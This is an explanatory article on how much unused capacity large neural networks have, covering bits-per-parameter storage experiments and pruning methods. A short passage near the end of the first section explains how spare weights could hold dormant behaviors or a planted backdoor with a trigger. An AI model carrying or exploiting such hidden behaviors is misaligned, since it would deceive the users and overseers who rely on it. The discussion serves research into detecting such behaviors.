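# How much unused capacity large neural networks have, and what could occupy it

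## What it means for a network to have unused capacity

Unused capacity, or spare capacity, is whatever a neural network could lose, or additionally hold, without performing worse. Interest in it comes from the common observation that large networks often keep working after engineers delete many of their internal numbers (parameters), round them off, or average them with those of another model. Trained networks tend to be simpler than their parameter counts suggest, as Farrugia-Roberts remarks in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023). It is harder to say how much of their capacity is unused, partly because researchers use the term for several different things.

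### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small calculations. The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and most counts of parameters include the biases. Neurons sit side by side in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. For a network with one input, one output and a single layer of h neurons in between, Farrugia-Roberts writes the whole calculation as

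f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

where tanh is the activation function, b is a neuron's incoming weight, c its bias and a its outgoing weight, and d is the bias of the output.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and ordinary neurons. Attention heads work in parallel and carry information from earlier parts of a text to the part being processed. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron's input weights as determining what activates it, and its output weights as determining what it then adds to the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

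These models read and write tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. For example, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

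Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this objective reveals little about how a network meets it. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which weights an ability depends on. Fine-tuning further adjusts the pretrained weights on a narrower task. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) stresses that all objectives then share one set of parameters, which is why teaching a model something new can disturb something it learned earlier.

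A lightly trained network may have unused capacity because training has not yet put its weights to use. One measure of how much a network has been trained is tokens per parameter, the amount of training text divided by the number of weights, or parameters. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, according to *training tokens per parameter*, a table from the research organisation Epoch AI, so the small version had 286 tokens per weight and the large one had 29. The usual reference point is 20, the ratio for the 2022 model Chinchilla, whose developers sought the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Developers now go far beyond that ratio. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares 257 base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining. Among those that use all their weights on every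 token, the median is about 210 tokens per parameter for models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 6,800 for those with fewer than 1 billion.

### Four meanings of spare capacity

A weight is deletable if setting it to zero leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The same test applies to neurons, attention heads and layers, and removing any of these from a trained network is called pruning. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) count a set of neurons as prunable when the network without them computes nearly the same function across the data. This is stricter than requiring the same accuracy, because two networks can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. They also note that removing neurons together can have a different effect from removing each alone. For example, removing either of two neurons may leave the network's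 behavior unchanged, while removing both alters it.

Some weights are necessary but carry little information. If every weight in a network is either +1 or −1, storing each one in 16 bits wastes 15 of those bits, even if the network needs every weight. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and *Neural Net Sparsity* lists quantization and pruning as separate techniques. Patterns across many weights can also shorten the description of a network. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights whose rows are all mixtures of ten basic rows can be stored as 20,000 numbers instead of a million, even if none of the weights is zero.

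A network has room to learn if it can be trained on something new without losing its old abilities. *Self-Reorganizing and Rejuvenating CNNs for Increasing Model Capacity Utilization* (2021) contrasts pruning, which removes irrelevant parameters, with "rejuvenating" them, which puts them back to use so that the network can do more. Research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, tracks this kind of capacity. *A continual learning survey* (2019), for instance, reports accuracy on the first task alongside the capacity left for later ones, giving the total for the model and the lowest and highest percentages among its layers. The layer matters because free weights near the output may be of little use to a task that needs more of the early layers. A network can have room to learn even if none of its weights could be deleted beforehand, since further training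 might rearrange what it already holds to fit in the new material.

Parts of a network can also be idle on a given set of inputs, meaning that they contribute nothing to processing those inputs. Some models leave weights idle by design. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, sends each token through about 37 billion of its roughly 670 billion weights, so about 94 percent are idle on any one token. They are not spare, because other tokens use them. (The model had 22 training tokens per parameter counting all its weights, or 400 counting only the active ones.) Idleness also arises unintentionally. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that stay at zero through a whole batch of text. The paper treats whether these neurons are idle and whether the model could have used them as separate questions.

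Formal definitions do not always match any of these. In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) ask how tightly one could restrict a class of networks in advance while still matching the unrestricted class's training error. They limit how strongly each layer can amplify differences in its input and how far the weights can move from their starting values. A network can satisfy tight limits of this kind with no weights removed and every neuron active.

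### Two examples in which the meanings come apart

A layer can have unused capacity even when none of its neurons is idle. For example, two neurons in a layer might have the same incoming weights and bias, so that both output the same number, h, on every input. If each has the outgoing weight a, together they send 2ah to the next layer. If one neuron is deleted and the other's output is doubled, the next layer still receives 2ah, whatever the input, so the layer has one more neuron than it needs. A search for inactive parts would miss this, because both neurons are active whenever h is not zero. The pair also has a shorter description ("the second is a copy of the first"), and merging the two frees a neuron to learn something else.

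Farrugia-Roberts gives general rules for removing neurons from one-layer networks of the kind written out above without changing the function they compute. Two neurons with the same incoming weight and bias can be merged into one, whose outgoing weight is the sum of the original two. Doubling is the special case in which the outgoing weights are equal. Two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are exact opposites can be merged in a similar way. A neuron with an incoming weight of zero contributes only a constant, which can be added to the output's bias instead. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero can be removed, however active it is. Farrugia-Roberts builds on an earlier proof by Sussmann that if none of these conditions holds, no smaller network of the same kind computes exactly the same function.

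Deleting one of the twin neurons halves their joint contribution unless the other's outgoing weight is doubled, so whether it counts as deletable depends on whether the remaining weights can be adjusted. Casper and colleagues construct a more extreme case by giving duplicate neurons large outgoing weights of opposite sign. If both neurons have activation h and their weights are 50 and −49, for example, the pair contributes 50h − 49h = h. Removing the first neuron changes the contribution to −49h, and removing the second changes it to 50h. Both neurons would appear essential in a test that deletes neurons and changes nothing else, although a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 could replace the pair exactly. Casper and colleagues call such neurons redundant, meaning that their activity can be calculated from that of their neighbors, and distinguish this from being prunable.

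The other example is a linear classifier, a simple model that sorts inputs into two groups. With ten inputs, it computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ and answers yes if the score is positive. Following the setting of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), suppose that in ordinary data only x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary, and the other seven inputs are always zero. The weights w₄ to w₁₀ then always multiply zero, so they could all be zero or all be a million without changing the classifier's decision on any ordinary example, in training or testing.

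On ordinary data these seven weights are both idle and deletable. They are also room to learn, since training could use them to produce any answer on inputs where x₄ is not zero without changing the network's answers on ordinary data. But they are spare in a weaker sense than the extra twin neuron, because merging the twins changes nothing on any input, while a single unusual input with x₄ = 1 is enough to make the network use w₄.

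The seven unused weights are easy to find because the data line up with the axes. If the data fill a tilted three-dimensional slice instead, all ten inputs can vary and a count of unused weights comes to zero, but seven independent combinations of weights can still change without affecting any score. For example, if a model has two inputs and x₁ always equals x₂, the score is (w₁ + w₂)x₁. The scores depend only on the sum of the weights, so adding 5 to w₁ and subtracting 5 from w₂ changes none of them.

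Manoj and Blum measure this kind of freedom with the memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which classifiers of a given type can assign any combination of labels, one per group, while still classifying ordinary data correctly. This measures how much one could add, which may differ from the number of weights one could delete.

### The yardstick and the inputs

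All these definitions include some version of "without getting worse", so they require a measure of performance. Suppose pruning lowers the probability of a correct next token from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy does not change because the correct token is still the model's top choice. The deleted weights therefore count as unused if we measure accuracy, but not if we measure loss.

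Measuring unused capacity also requires choosing a threshold. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) delete the smallest 2 percent of the weights in each layer, test the network, and repeat. The effective density is the share of weights remaining when accuracy has fallen past a set limit, in their case 5 percent. A stricter limit would give the same figure or a higher one. They don't retrain between deletions, because they want to measure the size of the solution the network actually learned. Retraining after each deletion is a way to find the smallest network that could do the task, which may be much smaller.

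A model can forget rare facts with almost no change in its average loss. If a fact matters for one token in a million, and forgetting it raises the loss on that token from 0.1 to 10, the average loss rises by about 0.00001. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) makes a related criticism of perplexity, a common restatement of the average loss, because one overall score per model cannot show which abilities compression has damaged. This is a problem because rare facts tend to be lost first, as Wang and Bagci found in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026).

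How much damage a test detects also depends on the form of its questions. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a model when the Azores were discovered. The intact model correctly answered "Around 1427". After pruning, it answered "the 15th century", which the test marked wrong, but it still picked the right date from a list of options, so a multiple-choice benchmark would record no damage. Guessing also earns 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options. Wang and Bagci correct for this by measuring ability above chance, so a fall from 85 to 55 percent on such a test counts as losing half the ability. They suspect that differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement over what compression destroys first, because earlier studies often scored one ability by exact written answers and another by multiple choice.

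Many pruning methods use a sample of text to decide which weights to remove, and researchers then use another sample to judge the result, so the choice of inputs matters at both steps. Wen and colleagues chose questions in several languages because the effects of pruning can differ between them. A single round can leave a model's English answers almost unchanged while seriously harming its Swahili answers, so someone who tested only in English would conclude that the removed weights were spare.

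### Why people ask

People most often compress large language models because they are expensive to run. A model with fewer weights, or with weights that take fewer bits, needs less memory and can need less computation. For this purpose, the smaller model only has to do well on the tasks its users will give it, so developers can remove weights that matter only for other tasks.

People who want to add knowledge to a model need to know how much new knowledge further training can add before it starts to displace what is already there. Neither the number of deletable weights nor a small file size measures this directly.

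Unused capacity is also a safety concern because it could hold dormant behaviors, which are things a network can do that do not appear on ordinary inputs. A backdoor is a dormant behavior that somebody planted, together with a trigger that sets it off. In the ten-dimensional classifier, a backdoor could use w₄, which can take any value without affecting ordinary decisions. In a large network, a dormant behavior may instead share its weights with useful abilities, in which case removing everything that looks idle on ordinary text could leave it in place.

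## How many bits a network can be trained to store

A network's unused capacity is the most information that training can store in it minus the information it already holds. Researchers have measured the first quantity, called the storage capacity, fairly directly. They usually divide it by the number of weights to get a figure in bits per parameter. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and picking one of 2,048 equally likely items takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048.

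### Measuring storage with random data

It is hard to measure how much a model has stored using ordinary text, because the model can predict much of that text without having stored it. For example, a model that answers a sum correctly may have seen that sum in training, or it may have learned to add. Sequences of randomly chosen tokens avoid this problem because no rule predicts the next token, so a model that predicts a sequence better than chance must have stored something about that sequence.

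Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models for a million steps on sets of 64-token sequences. They picked each token at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. They then looked at the probability p that a model gave to each correct token. The token's loss in bits is −log₂ p, which is the loss from the previous section with a base-2 logarithm. A model that has stored nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so the loss is 11 bits. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss falls to 1 bit, so its weights must have supplied the other 10. A compression program that used the model's predictions could encode a sequence in about as many bits as the total loss of its tokens.

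Adding up the savings over all sequences gives the number of bits stored. The procedure is then repeated with more sequences until this total stops rising, and the highest total counts as the capacity. Suppose a model has a million parameters and can hold 3.6 million bits. If it is trained on 1,000 sequences of 704 bits each, it can store all 704,000 bits. If it is trained on 20,000 sequences, which contain 14 million bits, it stores only 3.6 million, or about 180 of the 704 bits in each sequence.

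Morris and colleagues found a clear plateau of this kind at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, and doubling that to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored no extra data. The capacity figure comes from models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, although the study also included models of up to 1.5 billion.

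The plateau is a lower bound on what the weights could hold, because training may not find the best arrangement of them. It can also be too low if training is short. In a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, the model processed about 2 billion sequences, so it saw each of the 8 million sequences in the largest dataset about 256 times. It stored less of that dataset than of smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expected the total to keep rising with more training.

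### Facts about invented people

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured the storage of facts, which are closer than random tokens to what people want a model to know. The training data described up to 20 million invented people, each with a pronoun (2 options) and a random birth date (67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), field of study (100) and employer (263). That makes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names exist, which adds log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per person when there are 10 million people.

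A program then turned the facts into short biographies. To calculate how much a model had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and the tokens that state a fact, not the stock phrases around them. For example, identifying the right university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits, so a model that gives it a probability of one half has stored 7.2 bits.

At sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all of their dataset when storing the whole of it required at most 1.8 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the information about the 10 million people in the example above, at 51.6 bits each, would fill a model of about 260 million parameters.

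Storing 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures per fact. An exposure is one statement of the fact in the training text, in any wording. A single pass through a large collection of web pages may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and one to the birthday of a minor official. With 100 exposures per fact, networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Both results come from text that contained little except useful facts, and mixing in junk lowers them.

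The wording of the training text affects what a model can do with the facts it stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each biography 1,000 times in the same words, the models stored almost as many bits as when every repetition had new wording. However, they had found earlier that models trained on such unvaried text could recite it but answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning. A storage test can therefore count information that the model cannot use in other ways.

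With 1,000 exposures, the design of the network made little difference. Even models with attention but no ordinary neurons stored about 2 bits per parameter, although at 100 exposures they stored less than models with neurons by a factor of more than 1.5. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models that send each token through a few of 32 groups of weights. These models used only 8.8 percent of their weights on any one token, but their capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of models that use all their weights on every token. Weights that are idle on most inputs can evidently be full of facts about other things.

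Extra computation does not seem to add storage. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied the biography test to looped models, which run the same layers several times. Looping did not raise their capacity, according to the summary in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026).

### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits may come from differences in what the tests count. The biography test leaves out sentence structure, which the model also has to learn, while the random-sequence test counts every token.

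The amount a network stores also depends on how long it is trained. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time added only a few percent, so the figure was near its limit but had not quite reached it.

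Other kinds of random data give much lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers to attach a random label to each of many short inputs, and measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorization time rose steeply as the dataset filled more of that capacity. According to the curve they fitted, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorize, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. In practice, a model may stop memorizing more data long before it is full because the remaining bits take too long to store.

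Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter using 100,000 random strings of 100 zeros and ones. Some strings appeared much more often than others, as facts do in real text. The rarest appeared about 40 times during the training of their 12-layer models, which may partly explain the low figure. The researchers also counted a string as stored only when the model predicted at least 90 percent of its digits correctly, so partly learned strings added nothing to the total.

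In all these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The number of bits per weight is less settled, because it depends on the material, the amount of repetition and the scoring. The figure of 1,000 exposures also depends on earlier training. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings halfway through training, the models memorized the new set considerably faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new strings from a single presentation. The attention heads had apparently learned to pass on information about any string in a form that later layers could store easily.

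### Memorization and generalization at full capacity

In real text, a model can lower its loss by storing particular passages or by learning patterns that hold across many of them. Morris and colleagues call the first of these unintended memorization and the second generalization. To separate them, they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language, such as one trained on far more text. For a given passage,

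unintended memorization = (bits under the reference model) − (bits under whichever of the two models predicts the passage better).

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model being tested, the tested model stores 50 bits of information specific to that passage. If it takes 200 bits with both, the unintended memorization is zero, however well they predict the passage. A weaker reference model would capture fewer general patterns, so more of them would be counted as memorization.

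Morris and colleagues trained models of several sizes on growing collections of web text, with duplicate passages removed. The models memorized collections that were small enough to fit within their capacity. As the size of the collection approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the collection exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved again, and the model stored fewer bits about each passage. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store passages individually has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

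As the training set grows, it also becomes harder to tell whether a model saw a given passage. A model with 1.56 billion parameters was trained separately on 19 million and 171 million passages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 5.6 billion bits, or about 300 bits per passage in the smaller collection and 33 in the larger. A simple test that used only the loss to identify training passages scored 0.96 for the smaller collection and 0.55 for the larger, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

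Song and Ye found that a model can generalize well and still have unused capacity. They trained models on division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. With 113 numbers, half of all possible divisions make 6,328 training examples. If the answers followed no rule, storing them would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Some models well above this size learned the rule straight away, although they had room to memorize every answer. Song and Ye found that this happens where learning the rule is faster than memorizing an equally large list of random answers. In still larger models, memorization is faster and comes first.

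Both a shortage of capacity and the speed of learning can push a network toward general patterns, so a model that generalizes has not necessarily run out of capacity.

### Network width and the number of facts

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appears at first to contradict the proportional relation between weights and storage. The researchers looked for the smallest one-layer network that could memorize a given number of facts without error. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", with the object chosen at random. They used 11 datasets, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, and varied the network's width, d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network.

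The smallest sufficient width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N. Their best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Multiplying the number of facts by about 1,100, from 45 to 49,920, raised the width from 3.3 to 19 (averaged over three runs). A statistical test over the full range rejected both a straight line and a power law, although a power law still fitted the data up to 6,240 facts.

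For each dataset, an automatic search tried 60 combinations of settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three runs per combination. It varied the learning rate, how that rate declined over time, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each step used all the facts, and runs lasted up to 40,000 steps, so a network could train on each fact 40 times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's longest runs. Training on random batches had caused sudden jumps in the loss and made the networks appear to need more width.

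Basareh and colleagues attribute the less favorable scaling in earlier work to short training and limited tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N to the power 0.75, so the number of weights outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts. With the full search, they also found that a narrower network was enough when the facts were structured, either in mirrored pairs or with one fact following from two others.

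The caveat is that the embedding table grew with the dataset in these experiments. The table holds d numbers for each token, and each subject had its own token.

| Facts | Smallest width | Share of weights in the embedding table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
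| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

At 49,920 facts, the network had about 316,000 weights in the table and 4,600 outside it. The facts amount to 700,000 bits, which 4,600 weights of 16 bits each could not hold, so most of the information must be in the table. Across all the weights, storage levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter from 1,560 facts upward. This is close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found and below what Morris and colleagues found. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate, but their overall count gives little support for this.

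A further experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the table was far shorter, but the network needed a width of 45. Counting every weight, these two networks hold about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so the information seems to have moved from the table into the rest of the network with little change in storage per parameter. The logarithmic rule has not been tested with a fixed vocabulary, as in an ordinary language model.

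At a width of 8, going from 1 layer to 16 raised the number of facts stored from 730 to 4,850, an increase of only 6.6 times. However, the deeper networks used up most of their training time and might have stored more with a longer run.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If every fact takes up some weights, how much a model knows should give a clue to its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate the size of commercial models this way, whose developers often keep parameter counts secret. Li wrote 1,400 questions on facts, from well known to very obscure, that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened. Removing ambiguous questions left 1,311.

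Li first tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number in use, which fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies.

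The relation can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score, but with a wide margin. The 90 percent range extends by a factor of 3.2 in both directions, so Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Some models of known size fall well outside their range. Nemotron-70B scored like a model of 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scored like one of 18 billion. The estimates are also too low for models that often decline to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters at version 4.5 to 236 billion at version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

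Li introduces the method as an application of the storage limit, but the estimates depend little on that limit. Li puts the information in a founding year at about 9 bits, so 1,400 answers come to 12,600 bits, which some 6,300 weights could hold at 2 bits each. The estimates depend mainly on the observation that larger models tend to know rarer facts. The test can therefore compare models with one another, but it does not show how much of its capacity any of them has used.

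### The ceiling for a model with 8 billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes. Stored at 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, about four to eight times the size of the information that training could store in it. As with the weights of +1 and −1 in the previous section, this doesn't mean that most of the weights can be deleted. It also doesn't show how far they can be rounded.

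Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens. The amount of information in those tokens depends on how predictable the text is. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token. On that assumption, the training text holds between 1,900 and 3,500 times as much information as the model could store, and the model could keep at most 0.05 percent of it word for word. If better compression brought the text down to 1 bit per token, it would still hold 500 to 900 times as much as the model could store. Spread evenly across the training text, the model's capacity is between 0.001 and 0.002 bits per token.

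The comparison shows that the model cannot have stored most of its training text. It is weaker evidence that the model is full, because the text contains more information than training puts into the weights. Many facts appear in the text only a few times, while it took hundreds of exposures to fill the test models. The ceiling is also extrapolated from models with at most half a billion parameters, trained only on the test material.

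The larger difficulty is measuring how much a deployed model already stores. Its weights encode grammar, reasoning habits and many loose associations, and nobody knows how to measure these in bits. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that such structured knowledge takes up so much capacity that the space left for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. The argument is theoretical and supports a modeling assumption; the paper does not measure how much space is left. If it is right, a model could be nearly full while storing few facts of the kind these tests count.

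Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that text stored verbatim took up about 10 percent of the capacity of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They got the model to reproduce nearly a gigabyte of its training text, and others could compress the model to a few gigabytes without making it less useful. The estimate predates the bits-per-parameter measurements and treats the compressed model's size as its capacity. It covers only one model from an earlier generation, and only text that the model could reproduce exactly, so the other 90 percent was not necessarily free.

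A model that can learn new material does not necessarily have unused capacity, because the new material may overwrite the old. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the random strings halfway through training, their models learned the second set well but lost the first. Tan and colleagues avoided such losses by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), which stored 2 to 3.4 bits per added parameter. This result measures the capacity of the adapter but not the unused capacity of the original network.

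## What survives when weights, heads and layers are deleted

In pruning experiments, engineers have deleted half the weights or a third of the layers from some language models with little change in test scores. The deleted parts may have been unused, but they may also have done something that the tests do not measure or that the remaining parts can take over.

### Choosing which weights to delete

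The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, ranking them either within each layer or across the whole network. A short round of retraining usually follows. Size is an imperfect measure of a weight's importance, because the loss can be much more sensitive to a small weight than to a large one.

Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla, ranks weights by how much the loss would rise without them. Near the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, so its slope along each weight is almost zero, and the rise depends on how sharply the loss curves upward. If the curvature along a weight w is h, deleting w raises the loss by about ½hw². For example, deleting a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, while deleting a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 raises it by about 0.125.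 Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight first, although that raises the loss about six times as much.

This calculation treats each weight separately. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor from 1993, also accounts for the way weights interact, and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing one. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, give the error that remains after this adjustment as

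error = w² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

where w is the deleted weight, m is its position and H is the matrix of curvatures. Suppose a neuron adds together two inputs, each with a weight of 1. Both inputs have an average square of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Deleting the first weight and changing nothing else causes an average squared error of 1. Raising the second weight from 1 to 1.8 cuts the error to 0.36, because the second input usually resembles the first. The first weight was doing real work, but it is fairly cheap to delete because its neighbor can take over much of that work.

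### Pruning a language model in one pass

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so Frantar and Alistarh developed SparseGPT, which prunes without retraining. It runs a small sample of text through the model and prunes one layer at a time, keeping the layer's output as close as possible to the original. It works through the layer's weight matrix from left to right in blocks of 128 columns, deleting the weights whose removal causes the least error under the formula above, and adjusts the weights to their right to compensate. SparseGPT deleted 50 to 60 percent of the 175 billion weights in OPT-175B with little loss of accuracy. Magnitude pruning preserved the same model's accuracy only up to 10 percent, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30 percent.

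*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler method, Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.1 with an input of about 100 adds about 10 to the neuron's sum, ten times as much as a weight of 1 with an input of about 1. Input sizes often differ this much in large language models, where a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring half of the weights feeding into each neuron and leaves the others unchanged.

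Sun and colleagues tested the three methods on seven tasks. The table shows the average accuracy after each method deleted half the weights in the model's main matrices, which hold about 99 percent of its weights.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude pruning | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 66.3% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 66.7% |

The larger model lost almost nothing under Wanda, even though the method does not adjust the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. But it matters which half of the weights is deleted. Some chips run faster if two of every four neighboring weights are zero. With this pattern, Wanda still deleted half the weights, but accuracy fell to 48.5 percent on the 7-billion model and 62.8 percent on the 65-billion model.

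Compensating better for the deleted weights seems to add little accuracy. *OPTIMA* (2025) solves for the best adjustment to the remaining weights more exactly than SparseGPT does. With half of the weights deleted, this raised average accuracy from 42.4 to 42.7 percent on Llama 3.2 1B and left it at 57.0 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

Deleting the neurons ranked least important can also work worse than deleting neurons at random. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) compares the two methods. In eight models that use all their weights on every token, ranking did better by 1.6 to 13.8 percentage points on the worst-affected task. In a model with 26 billion weights that uses about 4 billion per token, random deletion did better by up to 16 points when half of the neurons remained and every group of weights had to keep the same width.

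Deleting half the weights also removes less than half of the information in a model's file. The pruned file must record the surviving values and their positions, and marking each position as kept or deleted takes up to one bit. With 16-bit values, the average falls from 16 bits per original weight to 9. This is still well above the 2 to 3.6 bits per weight that models stored during training in the previous section's experiments, so the pruned model could in principle hold everything the original had stored.

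### The lottery ticket experiment

If a small part of a trained network is enough, it would be cheaper to train only that part. Small networks of this kind usually learn poorly from a fresh start, however. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception with the following procedure:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
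3. Delete the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights in each layer.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it once more.

As a control, they kept the same pattern of connections but gave the surviving weights new random starting values.

Their simplest network had 266,000 weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. After about seven rounds of pruning, 21 percent of the weights were left, and the rewound network reached its lowest validation loss (loss on examples held back from training) 38 percent sooner than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5 percent of the weights left, at over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and returned to the full network's level with 3.6 percent left. With 21 percent left, the randomly restarted network took 2.5 times as long as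 the rewound one to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that can match its accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps. Frankle and Carbin called the successful small networks winning tickets. They also found them in three larger networks, which sorted small photographs into ten classes. The best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

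The starting values were random, but the weights to keep were chosen by training the full network repeatedly, up to 15 times or more. Recording which 21 percent of 266,000 weights to keep takes up to about 197,000 bits, so the pattern of connections can carry a good deal of information from those runs into what is meant to be a fresh start.

### Winning tickets in larger networks

The method worked less well on deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin could find winning tickets in two of them only by raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) then tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection. Here the original starting weights gave the pruned network almost no advantage. It reached an accuracy of 73.7 percent with them and 73.4 percent with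 new random ones. A network with randomly chosen connections reached 73.1 percent, and the full network reached 76.1 percent.

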